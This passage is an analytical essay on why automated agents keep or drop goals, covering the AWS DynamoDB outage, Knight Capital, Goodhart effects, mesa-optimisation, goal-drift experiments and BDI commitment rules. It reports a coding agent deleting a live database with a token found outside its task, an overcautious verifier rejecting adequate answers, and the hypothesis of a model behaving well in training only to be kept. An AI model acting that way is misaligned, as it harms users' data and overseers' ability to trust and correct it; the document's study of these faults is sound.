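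1. One Enactor checked its plan and began work, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The slow Enactor reached the region's main endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor, having finished its updates, started a clean-up that deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. The old plan now in use was among them.

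The deletion removed every address for the region's main endpoint. It also left the records in an inconsistent state, so none of the Enactors could apply another plan. AWS calls the fault a race condition, which means the result depended on the order in which separate programs happened to finish.

The clean-up process was also flawed. According to AWS, it chose which plans to delete by their age. Old plans are normally no longer in use, but not always. If the process had also checked whether a plan was in use, the slow Enactor would still have installed outdated addresses, but the endpoint would not have lost all its addresses.

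Engineers identified the cause within an hour and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, about two and a half hours after the failure began. By then the failure had also affected EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 management program keeps a temporary lease on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many that the attempts timed out, and it queued more. It made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting its machines at 4:14 a.m.

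Later that morning, another automated system tested new servers before their network settings had reached them. It sometimes marked working servers as failed and took them out of service, then put them back when they passed the next test. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off part of this automation so that all the healthy servers could return to service. According to AWS, the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after it began. The company then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans.

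### Comparing the three faults

These faults would be hard to find for different reasons. A reviewer who read about Power Peg's original design would have found a sensible stopping rule, and only a test after 2005 would have shown that the count no longer reached the routine. The SEC said in its order that a written requirement to retest the code could have exposed the problem.

The E-Mini program would have passed such a test, because it sold the right number of contracts at the right share of volume. To see that it lacked a check on price, somebody had to ask what else the seller cared about. Adding the check would then have meant deciding how bad a price should interrupt the sale, and a limit could have done harm by leaving the fund unprotected if the market kept falling. Knight, by contrast, only needed to restore a count that it had already decided to use.

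A test of the Amazon programs might also have missed the fault, since the check failed only when one Enactor was very slow and another finished at the wrong moment. An Enactor could repeat the check immediately before each change, but a newer plan could still arrive between the two unless the system carries out both as a single step that no other program can interrupt. Expiry dates and budgets can limit the damage when a check fails, but only if someone connects them to the program's actions, which Knight had not done with its $2 million limit.

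Under the blocked-route test, these programs behave like scripts or thermostats, because none of them searched for another route when blocked. When another Enactor blocked the slow one, it retried the same update. After the deletion, all three Enactors were stuck until people repaired the records by hand. Power Peg repeated one kind of step. The E-Mini program adjusted its speed to the volume of trading, but it had only one way to carry out its order.

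Serious damage is therefore poor evidence that a program was pursuing a goal. If the storage agent deletes the company's records, investigators should first look for the simpler faults described in this section, which could also occur in a script. The disk-use figure may have stopped updating, so the agent kept deleting after it had freed enough space. Its instructions may never have mentioned records. Or it may have confirmed in the morning that nobody was using a folder, then deleted it in the afternoon after an auditor had opened it.

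## What a delegated goal leaves out

The E-Mini seller left price out of its instructions, and the company left its records out of the instructions it gave the storage agent. Better drafting would have prevented either omission, but every delegated task leaves something out, because people divide a job so that whoever does each part has less to think about.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an agent that builds houses. This agent should not create a sub-agent whose only goal is to build stairs, because stairs matter only as part of a house. But if the sub-agent had to consider everything about the house, it would be a second house-builder, and delegating to it would save no work.

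### How dividing work narrows goals

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described how an organisation handles a problem too large for one person to think through. It splits the main goal into subgoals and gives each to a department, which then tends to ignore the other subgoals and the organisation's wider aims. March and Simon attributed this largely to attention and information. People notice what bears on their own subgoal, talk mostly to colleagues who share it, and receive reports about their own part of the business. A loyal, competent storage department might therefore delete records needed for an audit because news of the audit went to the legal department instead. The storage agent is in a similar position if it has the size and age of each file but receives nothing from the auditors.

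The sociologist Robert Merton described a different process in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy needs its officials to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for doing so. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". The rules then work badly in unforeseen cases. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. US officials ruled that Balchen could not become a citizen because Byrd's expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, even though the expedition was American.

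Merton's explanation depends on careers, pride and habit, which the storage agent doesn't have. The closest parallel in software is a system whose training rewarded it for a useful step toward the intended goal until it pursued that step instead of the goal.

In *Sub-optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, used "sub-optimization" for choosing the best option for one part of a problem by a measure suited to that part. He considered this unavoidable, since nobody can optimise everything at once, but the measure for the part may conflict with the aim of the whole. Wartime analysts, for example, had compared convoys by how many enemy submarines were sunk for each merchant ship lost. Large convoys did much better on this measure, but they took longer to assemble and crowded the ports when they arrived, so each ship delivered less cargo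 over a year. Analysts relying on the ratio could therefore have recommended convoys that were too large, even if they had calculated it perfectly.

Hitch's account fits the storage agent best because it requires no assumptions about the psychology of whoever does the work. It also suggests looking for problems by comparing the agent's measure with the company's across everything the agent could do.

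### The agent's score and the company's value

Suppose the company tells the storage agent to free 100 GB, but only 80 GB of the files are disposable. The rest are records. Let x be the number of gigabytes the agent frees, and assume that it deletes the disposable files first. Its task score is x, up to a maximum of 100. The value to the whole system is the same score minus 10 for each gigabyte deleted beyond 80:

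- if x is 80 or less: system value = x
- if x is between 80 and 100: system value = x − 10(x − 80)

| GB freed | Task score | System value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 90 | 90 | −10 |
| 100 | 100 | −100 |

Each gigabyte deleted after the first 80 raises the agent's score by 1 and lowers the system's value by 9. By about 89 GB, the lost records have cancelled the benefit of the earlier deletions. An agent that tries only to maximize its score will continue to 100 GB, leaving the system 180 points worse off than if the agent had stopped at 80.

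To detect the conflict, a tester has to ask for more space than deleting the disposable files would free, and then check what the agent deleted. Up to 80 GB the two measures are equal, so requests for 20, 50 and 80 GB will give the same results whether losing a gigabyte of records lowers the company's score by 10 points, 1,000 or none. Repeating those tests doesn't help, and neither does asking for 100 GB on a disk with 150 GB of disposable files.

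The assumed order of deletion also matters. An agent that sensibly starts with the disposable files will pass every easy test, whereas one that started with the largest files might delete some records straight away, so even an easy test could expose the fault.

A stand-in measure can track the real aim over the usual range of outcomes, then diverge sharply from it when a system pushes the measure further. Demski and Garrabrant call this "extremal Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The problem may never become visible when optimisation is weak.

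One possible remedy is to optimise less hard. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilisation, in which the agent ranks its options by score and picks at random from the top fraction f. If the score overstates the true value by c on average across all the options, it overstates it by at most c/f on average across that top fraction.

In the storage case, suppose the options are all amounts from 0 to 100 GB, each equally likely. The task score overstates the value to the system by 20 on average. If the agent picks from the top half, the average overstatement is 20/0.5 = 40 and the average score is 75, so the system gets 35 on average. If it picks from the top 1%, the system gets about −95. Picking from the top half avoids the worst result but is much worse for the system than stopping at 80. The method also needs a trusted set of options to start from, and Demski and Garrabrant say it is unclear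 where that set would come from.

### Goals that nobody assigned

The company chose the storage agent's goal, so someone can read the instruction and notice that it doesn't mention records. A trained system may also have a goal that nobody wrote down. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines how this could happen.

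In machine learning, engineers choose an objective, and a training algorithm searches for model settings that score well on it. The resulting model might also work by searching, in its case through possible plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and this kind of model a mesa-optimiser. The mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one used in training.

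In one example, engineers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, an agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. Training would have ended by then, so it could not correct the agent.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer misalignment, where the training objective differs from what the programmers want, from inner misalignment, where the model's own objective differs from the training objective. If engineers trained a storage agent with a score that doesn't penalise lost records, that would be an outer problem, much like the company's faulty instruction. Suppose instead that the score does penalise lost records, but every training disk keeps its records in a folder called "accounts".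 The agent might learn to spare that folder and delete records stored anywhere else, which would be an inner problem.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that "mesa-optimiser" refers to a whole trained network that works by optimising, not to a subsystem or smaller agent inside that network. The storage agent is a subsystem of the system it serves, but whether it is also a mesa-optimiser depends on how its network computes its choices. Its behaviour alone cannot show this, because an object can produce a result without searching for ways to achieve it, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle.

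Demski and Garrabrant use "subsystem alignment" for the general problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against each other. They suggest that the problem may not be very difficult for subsystems that people design entirely, or for subgoals that an AI system sets explicitly, if the designer knows how to delegate goals reliably. That condition may be hard to meet, since the storage company designed its task explicitly and still got it wrong, although it can at least read and correct its instruction.

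Delegation is harder when designers do not know how to solve a problem and search for a program that can. Any goal the program has will tend to be a useful shortcut, easier to pursue than the real objective but different from it. If the program is also too complex to read, the designers have to rely on tests. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be catastrophic. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before they print 0. The longest such delay grows faster with program length than any computable function, so in the worst case no practical amount of testing can rule out a 0.

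Researchers have since confirmed parts of this theory. The agent that ran to the coin's old location, described by Bengio and colleagues, showed that a trained system can competently pursue the wrong result, though its behaviour alone does not show that it was searching through plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) looked inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It found an internal planning process and a learned way of valuing moves, and concluded that mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist, although no examples were known in 2019.

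A planner in a puzzle-playing network is not evidence of a harmful goal, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* says it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal. More speculatively, a mesa-optimiser might behave well during training only so that its developers keep it, then pursue its own objective once in use. The 2019 arguments show how this could happen, but not that it is likely.

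### When a subgoal takes over

Language-model agents also set their own subgoals as they work. To answer a question about an actress, for example, an agent may first need to find out who starred in a film. Researchers call it "goal drift" when an agent moves away from its original goal over time, which can happen when a temporary subgoal displaces that goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment firm. A language model managed the firm's shares, with the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs, its instructions told it to maximise profit first, as a step towards that goal. Once the fund reached a certain size, such as $5 billion, the profit goal lapsed, and the model was to return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares. The model had to look up the fund's size and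 recognise when the fund had reached the target.

The researchers compared each run with a baseline in which the model pursued low emissions from the start. If the model put 80% of its available money into low-emission shares in the baseline but only 60% after the profit phase, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score measured how many high-emission shares the model had failed to sell.

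The experiment covered four models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested as well as its baseline in all 240 runs, even after 64 simulated quarters of seeking profit, although it left a few shares unsold in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Overall, the models drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought. An agent may therefore resume its main goal without undoing what it did for the subgoal.

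One possible cause of the drift was that the original instruction was too far back in the conversation. To test this, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, the unit of text a model reads. Most models drifted much less. The researchers then kept the structure of the conversation but replaced the model's past replies and actions with random text. Drift increased with the number of these random examples. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

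Other runs had no profit phase, but the model received news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal without ordering it to switch. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to seek profit. A stronger prompt almost eliminated drift. For the profit-seeking models, it described profit as their "one and only goal", with an instruction to ignore emissions completely.

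The stronger prompt would be a poor fix for the storage agent, because telling it to think only about disk use would make it less likely to notice the records. The emails were distractions in the experiment, but in a real firm, emails from stakeholders who object to a strategy may be evidence of what the firm wants, so responding to them may not be drift. An agent that never responds to such emails will score well on this test but may still pursue a goal the firm no longer has.

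Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their results show that an agent can keep acting on a subgoal after finishing it, but not how often agents in 2026 do this.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in agents that search for information. In one example, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs, but it then runs three more searches about the same film instead of moving to the next step, though each search looks reasonable on its own. In another, a verifier agent checks other agents' answers and keeps rejecting ones that already meet the user's need, so the group keeps revising and may fail a task it had effectively completed. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the verifier giving too much weight to its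 own goal of admitting only answers beyond doubt. They cite earlier studies of the fault but do not measure how often verifiers make this error.

Their remedy is a separate "steering agent" that watches the work and, after each step, quickly decides whether to intervene. It reasons at length and writes guidance only if it decides to intervene. The researchers trained it by continuing tasks from the same point with and without its guidance and comparing the results. They measured performance by how closely the answers matched the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over seven sets of questions.

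A single search agent scored 42.7 without a steering agent. An untrained steering agent raised this by 1.84 points and a trained one by 6.66, with slightly less than one intervention per task. When the same untrained model instead checked answers at the end, the score fell by about a point. In a group of five agents, an untrained steering agent that intervened at every handoff lowered the score by 7.14 points and increased turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. A trained one raised the score by 5.34 points.

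Some of these gains may have come from good advice about searching rather than from correcting goal drift, because the steering agent ran on a stronger model than the search agent it supervised. But the untrained version used the same stronger model and helped much less, so the training mattered. The losses in the five-agent group also show that a supervisor can do harm by intervening too often, much like the overcautious verifier.

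### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a separate company from Cursor's maker, hosted the database. ABC News's report, Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, mistakenly calls Cursor Railway's code editor.

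PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the events in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers use them, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, which nobody had asked it to do. To get access, it searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the volume and the live database stored on it within nine seconds.

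In Railway's own report, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account, that the command took effect immediately, and that no one had told the agent to delete a database. The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane, who wrote before Railway recovered the data, believed that the deletion had destroyed all backups from the past three months. Abdelwahab says that it only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also kept copies elsewhere. According to Leib, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane getting in touch. By then, rental companies had spent a Saturday serving customers whose reservations they could not find.

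Fixing the credentials was a subgoal of the staging task. Deleting the volume may have looked like a way to achieve it, and the subgoal included no information about what else the volume contained. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation is weak evidence of how it made the decision, because AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes. If the explanation is accurate, the agent was wrong about a fact it could have looked up.

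The agent also quoted a rule it had been operating under, which prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code. Crane and the agent both treated the deletion as a violation of this rule. The rule's purpose clearly covers deleting a database, but its literal wording does not, because the command that deleted the volume was not a git command.

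## Rules for keeping and dropping a goal

No set of instructions covers everything, as the PocketOS deletion showed, so it matters under what conditions an agent will drop a goal that no longer makes sense. Between 1987 and 1991, computer scientists set out several possible rules for keeping or dropping goals, using a model that describes an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

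In the belief-desire-intention model, an agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong or out of date. Its desires are the results it would like to bring about, which may conflict. Its intentions are the courses of action it has chosen and is now carrying out. All three can be ordinary data, and Rao and Georgeff note in *BDI Agents* (1995) that a system's beliefs may be just a variable or a database.

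The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that intentions have a role of their own. An agent could manage without them if it worked out afresh, at every moment, which action looked best, but people have limited time to think. Once they settle on a plan, they mostly treat the question as closed and fit later decisions around it. Someone who reopened every decision whenever anything changed would get very little done.

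Rao and Georgeff found the same problem in air traffic control. A program that decides the landing order of aircraft has to deal with changing wind. Under decision theory, it would recalculate the order after every change, but that takes time, and the wind may change again before it finishes. A conventional program would carry out its first answer even if conditions on the runway had made it unworkable. A commitment is a compromise in which the agent keeps to its plan until certain conditions arise.

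OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one of which chose the landing order. That agent kept to its order until it believed all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed the next one could meet its assigned time. If the wind shifted but the next aircraft could still arrive on time, the agent did not recalculate, even though there might now have been a better order.

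### Three commitment rules

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, defined three commitment rules. They all start with "keep the intention until" and differ in what follows:

- **Blind commitment:** the agent believes it has achieved the result.
- **Single-minded commitment:** the agent believes it has achieved the result, or no longer believes the result is possible.
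- **Open-minded commitment:** the agent believes it has achieved the result, or the result is no longer one of its goals.

In their notation, where φ is the intended result, these are:

- blind: INTEND(inevitable ◊φ) U BEL(φ)
- single-minded: INTEND(inevitable ◊φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◊φ))
- open-minded: INTEND(inevitable ◊φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◊φ))

In this notation, the future is a tree that branches wherever events could go differently. "Inevitable" means on every branch, "optional" means on at least one, and ◊ means at some point. U stands for "until", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". So ¬BEL(optional ◊φ) means the agent does not believe there is a branch on which φ comes true. Under the full rule, if an agent has the intention now, the formula holds on every branch from now on.

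In this theory, a goal is narrower than a desire. An agent's goals must be consistent with each other, and the agent must believe it can achieve them. An open-minded agent also stops pursuing a result when it no longer believes the result is possible, because the result can then no longer be one of its goals.

The theory also requires every intention to be among the agent's goals. While a blindly committed agent keeps an intention, it must therefore also keep the goal and the belief that the goal is achievable, so it can never accept that it has failed. In the 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff describe this agent as refusing to revise a belief or desire when the revision would go against a commitment. A single-minded agent will revise its beliefs in that case, and an open-minded agent will revise both its beliefs and its desires.

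A single-minded agent gives up its goal as soon as it stops believing that it can succeed. "Single-minded" is therefore milder here than in ordinary speech, where it suggests someone who won't let any obstacle stop them. Refusing to admit that a cause is lost is closer to blind commitment.

The rules depend on the agent's beliefs, which may be false. Knight Capital's Power Peg routine had a sensible stopping rule, but it kept trading because the count of traded shares no longer reached the routine. An agent under any of the three rules could also continue after succeeding if it never received evidence of its success. Rao and Georgeff proved that a blindly committed agent always comes to believe it has succeeded, but their proof assumes that no agent keeps an intention forever, which excludes agents that are permanently stuck. The belief is also certain to be correct only if all the agent's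 beliefs about its success are true, and they concede that real agents often don't meet this condition.

### A legal hold on the records

In earlier sections, the storage agent's instruction was faulty from the start. The commitment rules are easier to compare with a goal that was reasonable when the company set it. Suppose the company no longer has to keep some of its old records, and it tells the agent to free 100 GB by deleting them. After the agent has deleted 50 GB, a customer sues, and the company's lawyers place a legal hold on the remaining records, which means staff must preserve them as possible evidence. The lawyers announce the hold by email, but nobody changes the agent's permissions.

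A blindly committed agent keeps trying until it believes it has freed 100 GB, even if an administrator locks all the files.

A single-minded agent also continues, because it can still delete the files. Even if it read the lawyers' email and believed that the records are under a legal hold, that the company wants to keep them and that deleting them may be illegal, its rule would still give it no reason to stop, since none of this makes deletion impossible. An administrator could stop it by removing its permission to delete, but only if the agent then believed that it had no other way to delete the files. As the blocked-route test showed, a capable agent may find another way.

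An open-minded agent stops only if the hold changes its own goals. The hold has changed what the company wants, but an agent whose only goal is to delete 100 GB of records still has that goal. If the agent also has the goal of complying with legal holds, it cannot keep both once it learns of the hold, because its goals must be consistent. Rao and Georgeff's rule does not determine which one to drop. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes suggest in a footnote to *On Acting Together* (1990) that an agent could rank its goals and drop any that conflicts with a higher one. If the company had ranked compliance above deleting records, the agent would stop at 50 GB.

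The table shows what each agent does when the hold is the only change, when the company also blocks deletion, and when it instead tries to remove deletion from the agent's goals.

| Rule | Hold announced by email | Agent has evidence that every way of deleting is blocked | Company tries to remove deletion from the agent's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Continues | Keeps trying | Continues |
| Single-minded | Continues | Stops | Continues |
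| Open-minded | Continues, unless the hold changes its goals | Stops | Stops |

The last column follows from the requirement that every intention also be a goal. A single-minded agent may drop its intention only when it has succeeded or no longer believes it can. Until then it has to keep the goal as well, whatever the company wants. A real system might not enforce this so strictly, but if it follows the single-minded rule, editing its list of goals may not stop a task already under way.

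None of the three rules refers to the company's objective. This is the fourth step of the argument in the first section. Open-minded commitment is the most responsive of the three, but someone or something still has to update the agent's goals when the company's wishes change.

The storage agent may not intend the loss of the evidence, either. Rao and Georgeff use the example of a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt, but does not intend the pain. They designed their logic so that an agent need not adopt the foreseen side effects of its actions as goals. This is sensible, since otherwise the patient would have to aim at being in pain. But it also means that the storage agent can foresee the loss of the evidence without that loss conflicting with any of its goals. The patient can still plan for the pain by bringing a painkiller. The storage agent could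 similarly copy the records before deleting them, but only if it had a goal that the copies would serve.

### Open-minded about ends, single-minded about means

Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent, which is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. It can change what it aims for, but once it has committed to a method, it does not reconsider that method while it still believes it can carry it out. This saves effort. For example, a storage agent that had chosen to delete old records would not stop after every file to consider whether compression might be better.

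Taken literally, the single-minded rule causes a problem when the agent drops the end before it has finished the means. Suppose that, instead of being sued, the company moves its business to a new computer system after the agent has deleted 50 GB. The company no longer needs space on the old disks, so the agent drops the goal of freeing space. But its intention to delete the records is a separate commitment that it can still carry out, so the rule would have it delete the other 50 GB for no purpose. To avoid this, the commitment to the means has to depend on the agent still having the end.

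### Persistent and relative goals

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had already proposed a way to make one commitment depend on another. They presented their theory at a conference, in *Intention = Choice + Commitment* (1987), and developed it in a long article, *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude, but Cohen and Levesque build it out of beliefs and goals. Their main building block is the persistent goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out its formal definition, under which an agent has a persistent goal p if:

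1. it has the goal that p will be true later;
2. it believes that p is not true now;
3. it will not drop the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

Cohen and Levesque call an agent with this kind of commitment "fanatical", although it gives up when it believes success is impossible. Rao and Georgeff equate this agent with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true. The two definitions differ slightly when an agent is unsure. If the delete command fails for no clear reason, a single-minded agent may stop because it no longer believes it can delete the files. A fanatical agent continues until it positively believes it will never succeed.

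An agent can have a persistent goal without putting much effort into it. Creel recounts an objection by Munindar Singh, who imagined having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should be on top of Mount Everest. In the example, Singh is always right about whether Kohl is there and never concludes that Kohl won't get there. According to one of Cohen and Levesque's theorems, Kohl will then eventually reach the summit, even if neither man does anything about it. Singh blamed this result partly on the assumption that agents never pursue a goal forever. Rao and Georgeff made a similar assumption in their proof about blind commitment. To ensure that a real agent eventually stops, engineers have to build in a mechanism such as a time limit.

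The relative form of a persistent goal adds a reason, q. Levesque and colleagues define it as follows, where □ means "always":

PGOAL(p, q) = BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(◊p) ∧ [GOAL(◊p) until BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q)]

The agent keeps goal p until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q, the reason for the goal, is false. For the storage agent, p could be "100 GB of old records are gone" and q could be "nobody needs these records". When the agent learns of the legal hold, it believes that q is false, so it can stop at 50 GB even though it could still delete the rest.

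Strictly, the definition only releases the agent from its commitment at that point. It still allows the agent to keep the goal, so an engineer who wants the agent to stop must add that as a separate step.

The reason for one goal can be another goal. Levesque and colleagues expect this to be the most common use of reasons, because it ties a subgoal to its parent. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping disk use under a limit. It therefore adopts the subgoal of freeing 100 GB, and to do that, the further subgoal of deleting old records. If someone installs a larger disk and use falls below the limit, the agent no longer has its first goal. The first subgoal then loses its reason, and so does the second. The theory assumes that agents always have correct beliefs about their own goals, so once the agent knows that the disk is large enough, it needs no new information to recognize that these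 reasons are gone. An agent whose subgoals depended on its main goal in this way would not have the mixed agent's problem.

### Commitment rules in programming languages

Programmers have built some of these rules into languages for writing agents. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduced GOAL, a language whose agents use blind commitment by default. After each action, the agent removes any goal it now believes it has achieved. It keeps all the others unless the programmer has told it when to use a special "drop" action.

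Their example is an agent that buys two books online for its user, a book by Dennett and Bratman's 1987 book. It has four rules, for going to the shop's website, searching for a book, putting the book in the cart and paying. None uses the drop action. If a friend gave the user one of the books before the agent had paid, the agent would buy it anyway, because its goal is to have bought the book. The programmer could add a rule to drop the goal when the user already has a copy, but would have to foresee this case and give the agent some way to find out whether the user has one.

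Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), call single-minded commitment "widely accepted" but show that it can be unsuitable for subgoals. In their example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop for a can of soda, but the shop has sold out of soda and has bottled water. An agent written in an earlier language, AgentSpeak, might give up on quenching its thirst as soon as its plan was blocked. An agent written in another, CANPLAN, might wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. Sardina and Padgham designed a new version, CANPLAN2, in which the agent gives up on the soda and buys water. The agent also drops a subgoal when it achieves or gives up the parent goal.

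In CANPLAN2 the programmer gives each such goal a success condition, a procedure and a failure condition. The failure condition can be anything that should end the attempt. For example, a cleaning robot can give up cleaning when it has other work, even though the room is still dirty and the robot could still clean it. An engineer could use this for the storage agent:

- success: the agent has freed 100 GB
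- procedure: delete old records
- failure: there is a legal hold on the records

After each step, the agent takes in any new information and checks its goals against both conditions. Sardina and Padgham prove that if an agent starts with no goal that it believes has succeeded or failed, it will never end one of these cycles still pursuing such a goal. With this failure condition, the storage agent would stop soon after learning of the hold. The proof covers only the conditions the programmer wrote and the information that reached the agent. A relative goal has the same two limits.

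### When the reason is missing or out of sight

People may never have stated the reason that matters. The company might have told the storage agent to delete old records "because we are short of disk space". If the agent treated this as its only reason, it would keep deleting after the lawyers announced the hold, because the company would still be short of disk space. The company was also assuming that nobody needed the records, which seemed too obvious to mention. It may have been relying on many such assumptions, including that the law allows the deletion and that the agent has the right folder, and the goal lapses if any one of them stops being true.

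Tying a subgoal to its parent does not prevent a harmful action if the parent goal is still in force. The PocketOS agent was still trying to fix its credentials when it deleted the storage volume, so making the deletion depend on that goal would not have stopped it. The agent would have had to make the deletion depend on a different reason, such as "this volume is used only for testing", and check whether that was true.

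A broader reason, such as "the company still wants this", would cover every case. Cohen and Levesque allow for such reasons, since in their theory one agent's intentions can depend on its beliefs about another agent's intentions. But the agent then has to find out what the company wants.

This can be difficult because the agent may be unable to observe that its reason has gone. The lawyers sent their email to the staff, but the storage agent may receive only the size and age of each file. On Monday it correctly believed that nobody needed the records. If nothing updates that belief, the agent will still hold it on Tuesday, after the legal hold begins. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition, the agent can drop the goal on that ground only once it believes its reason is false, so without new information it keeps working.

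An engineer could reverse this default by having the agent stop unless it has recent confirmation that its reason still holds. The storage agent would then pause if nobody had confirmed within the past day that it was allowed to delete the records. Levesque and colleagues mention a simple version of this for goals that several agents share, in which the commitment ends on an expiry date. The agent needs only a clock to know when to stop, so it can do so even if it cannot read the lawyers' email. However, it will also stop useful work whenever a confirmation arrives late, and somebody has to spend time providing the confirmations.

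## When checking is worth its cost, and to whom

The storage agent could ask the lawyers about every file before deleting it. It would never breach a legal hold, but freeing 100 GB might take months, and the lawyers would have little time for anything else. An agent with limited time has to skip most of the checks it could make. Since the late 1980s, researchers have proposed several ways to choose which checks to make. Most of them weigh a check's benefits and drawbacks for the agent, which is a problem when skipping the check harms someone else.

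### A cheap filter in front of deliberation

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the same difficulty as in the air traffic example, that the world may change while an agent is still thinking. They therefore proposed a design in which an agent's existing plans limit what it has to think about:

1. One part of the agent looks for ways to carry out its plans, and another watches for opportunities and threats. Both propose options.
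2. A "compatibility filter" compares each option with the existing plans. Options that fit go forward to deliberation, where the agent weighs them against each other.
3. The agent normally ignores any option that conflicts with its plans.
4. A second mechanism, the "filter override", holds a list of conditions that justify reopening a plan. If a conflicting option meets one of them, the agent deliberates about whether to keep the plan.

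Once the storage agent has planned to delete 100 GB of records, the filter discards the option of keeping them because it conflicts with the plan. If the override list includes "any message from the legal department", the lawyers' email makes the agent reconsider the plan, though it may still decide to continue deleting them.

The philosopher Cariani (2024), in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, stresses that the override, which tests whether to reconsider a plan, must take much less effort than deliberation. Otherwise the agent could just deliberate every time. A test that takes so little effort will sometimes be wrong. Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible errors with Rosie, a robot that sets off to fix a faulty computer screen and brings a new picture tube. If she finds that someone has turned the contrast down, she should reconsider, because turning it up is far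 cheaper than fitting a tube. If she finds that the old tube is repairable, comparing repair with replacement may take more time than the better choice saves. She may also find a spare tube of a slightly different kind. Ignoring it is usually sensible, but occasionally the spare is better and a quick comparison would have been worthwhile.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent "cautious" when it reconsiders its plan in response to a conflicting option and "bold" when it doesn't. They argue that no design can make an agent cautious only when reconsidering is worthwhile. If an agent deliberated exactly when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, it could skip the deliberation and take the new option each time. If the override that triggers reconsideration is more sensitive, the agent wastes more time on pointless deliberation, but if it is less sensitive, the agent misses more of the changes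 that matter.

Whether caution is worthwhile also depends on what the agent values. Bratman and colleagues suggest that Rosie should reconsider more readily if tubes are expensive and she knows it. If she didn't know what tubes cost, or if her task were only to maximize repairs per day, she would have little reason to look for a cheaper repair, however much money the company was losing.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

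Researchers have tested these policies in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette introduced in 1990. In the original version, an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simpler version in which the agent fills a hole by walking to it. Holes appear and vanish as the agent moves, so a hole may be gone by the time the agent reaches it.

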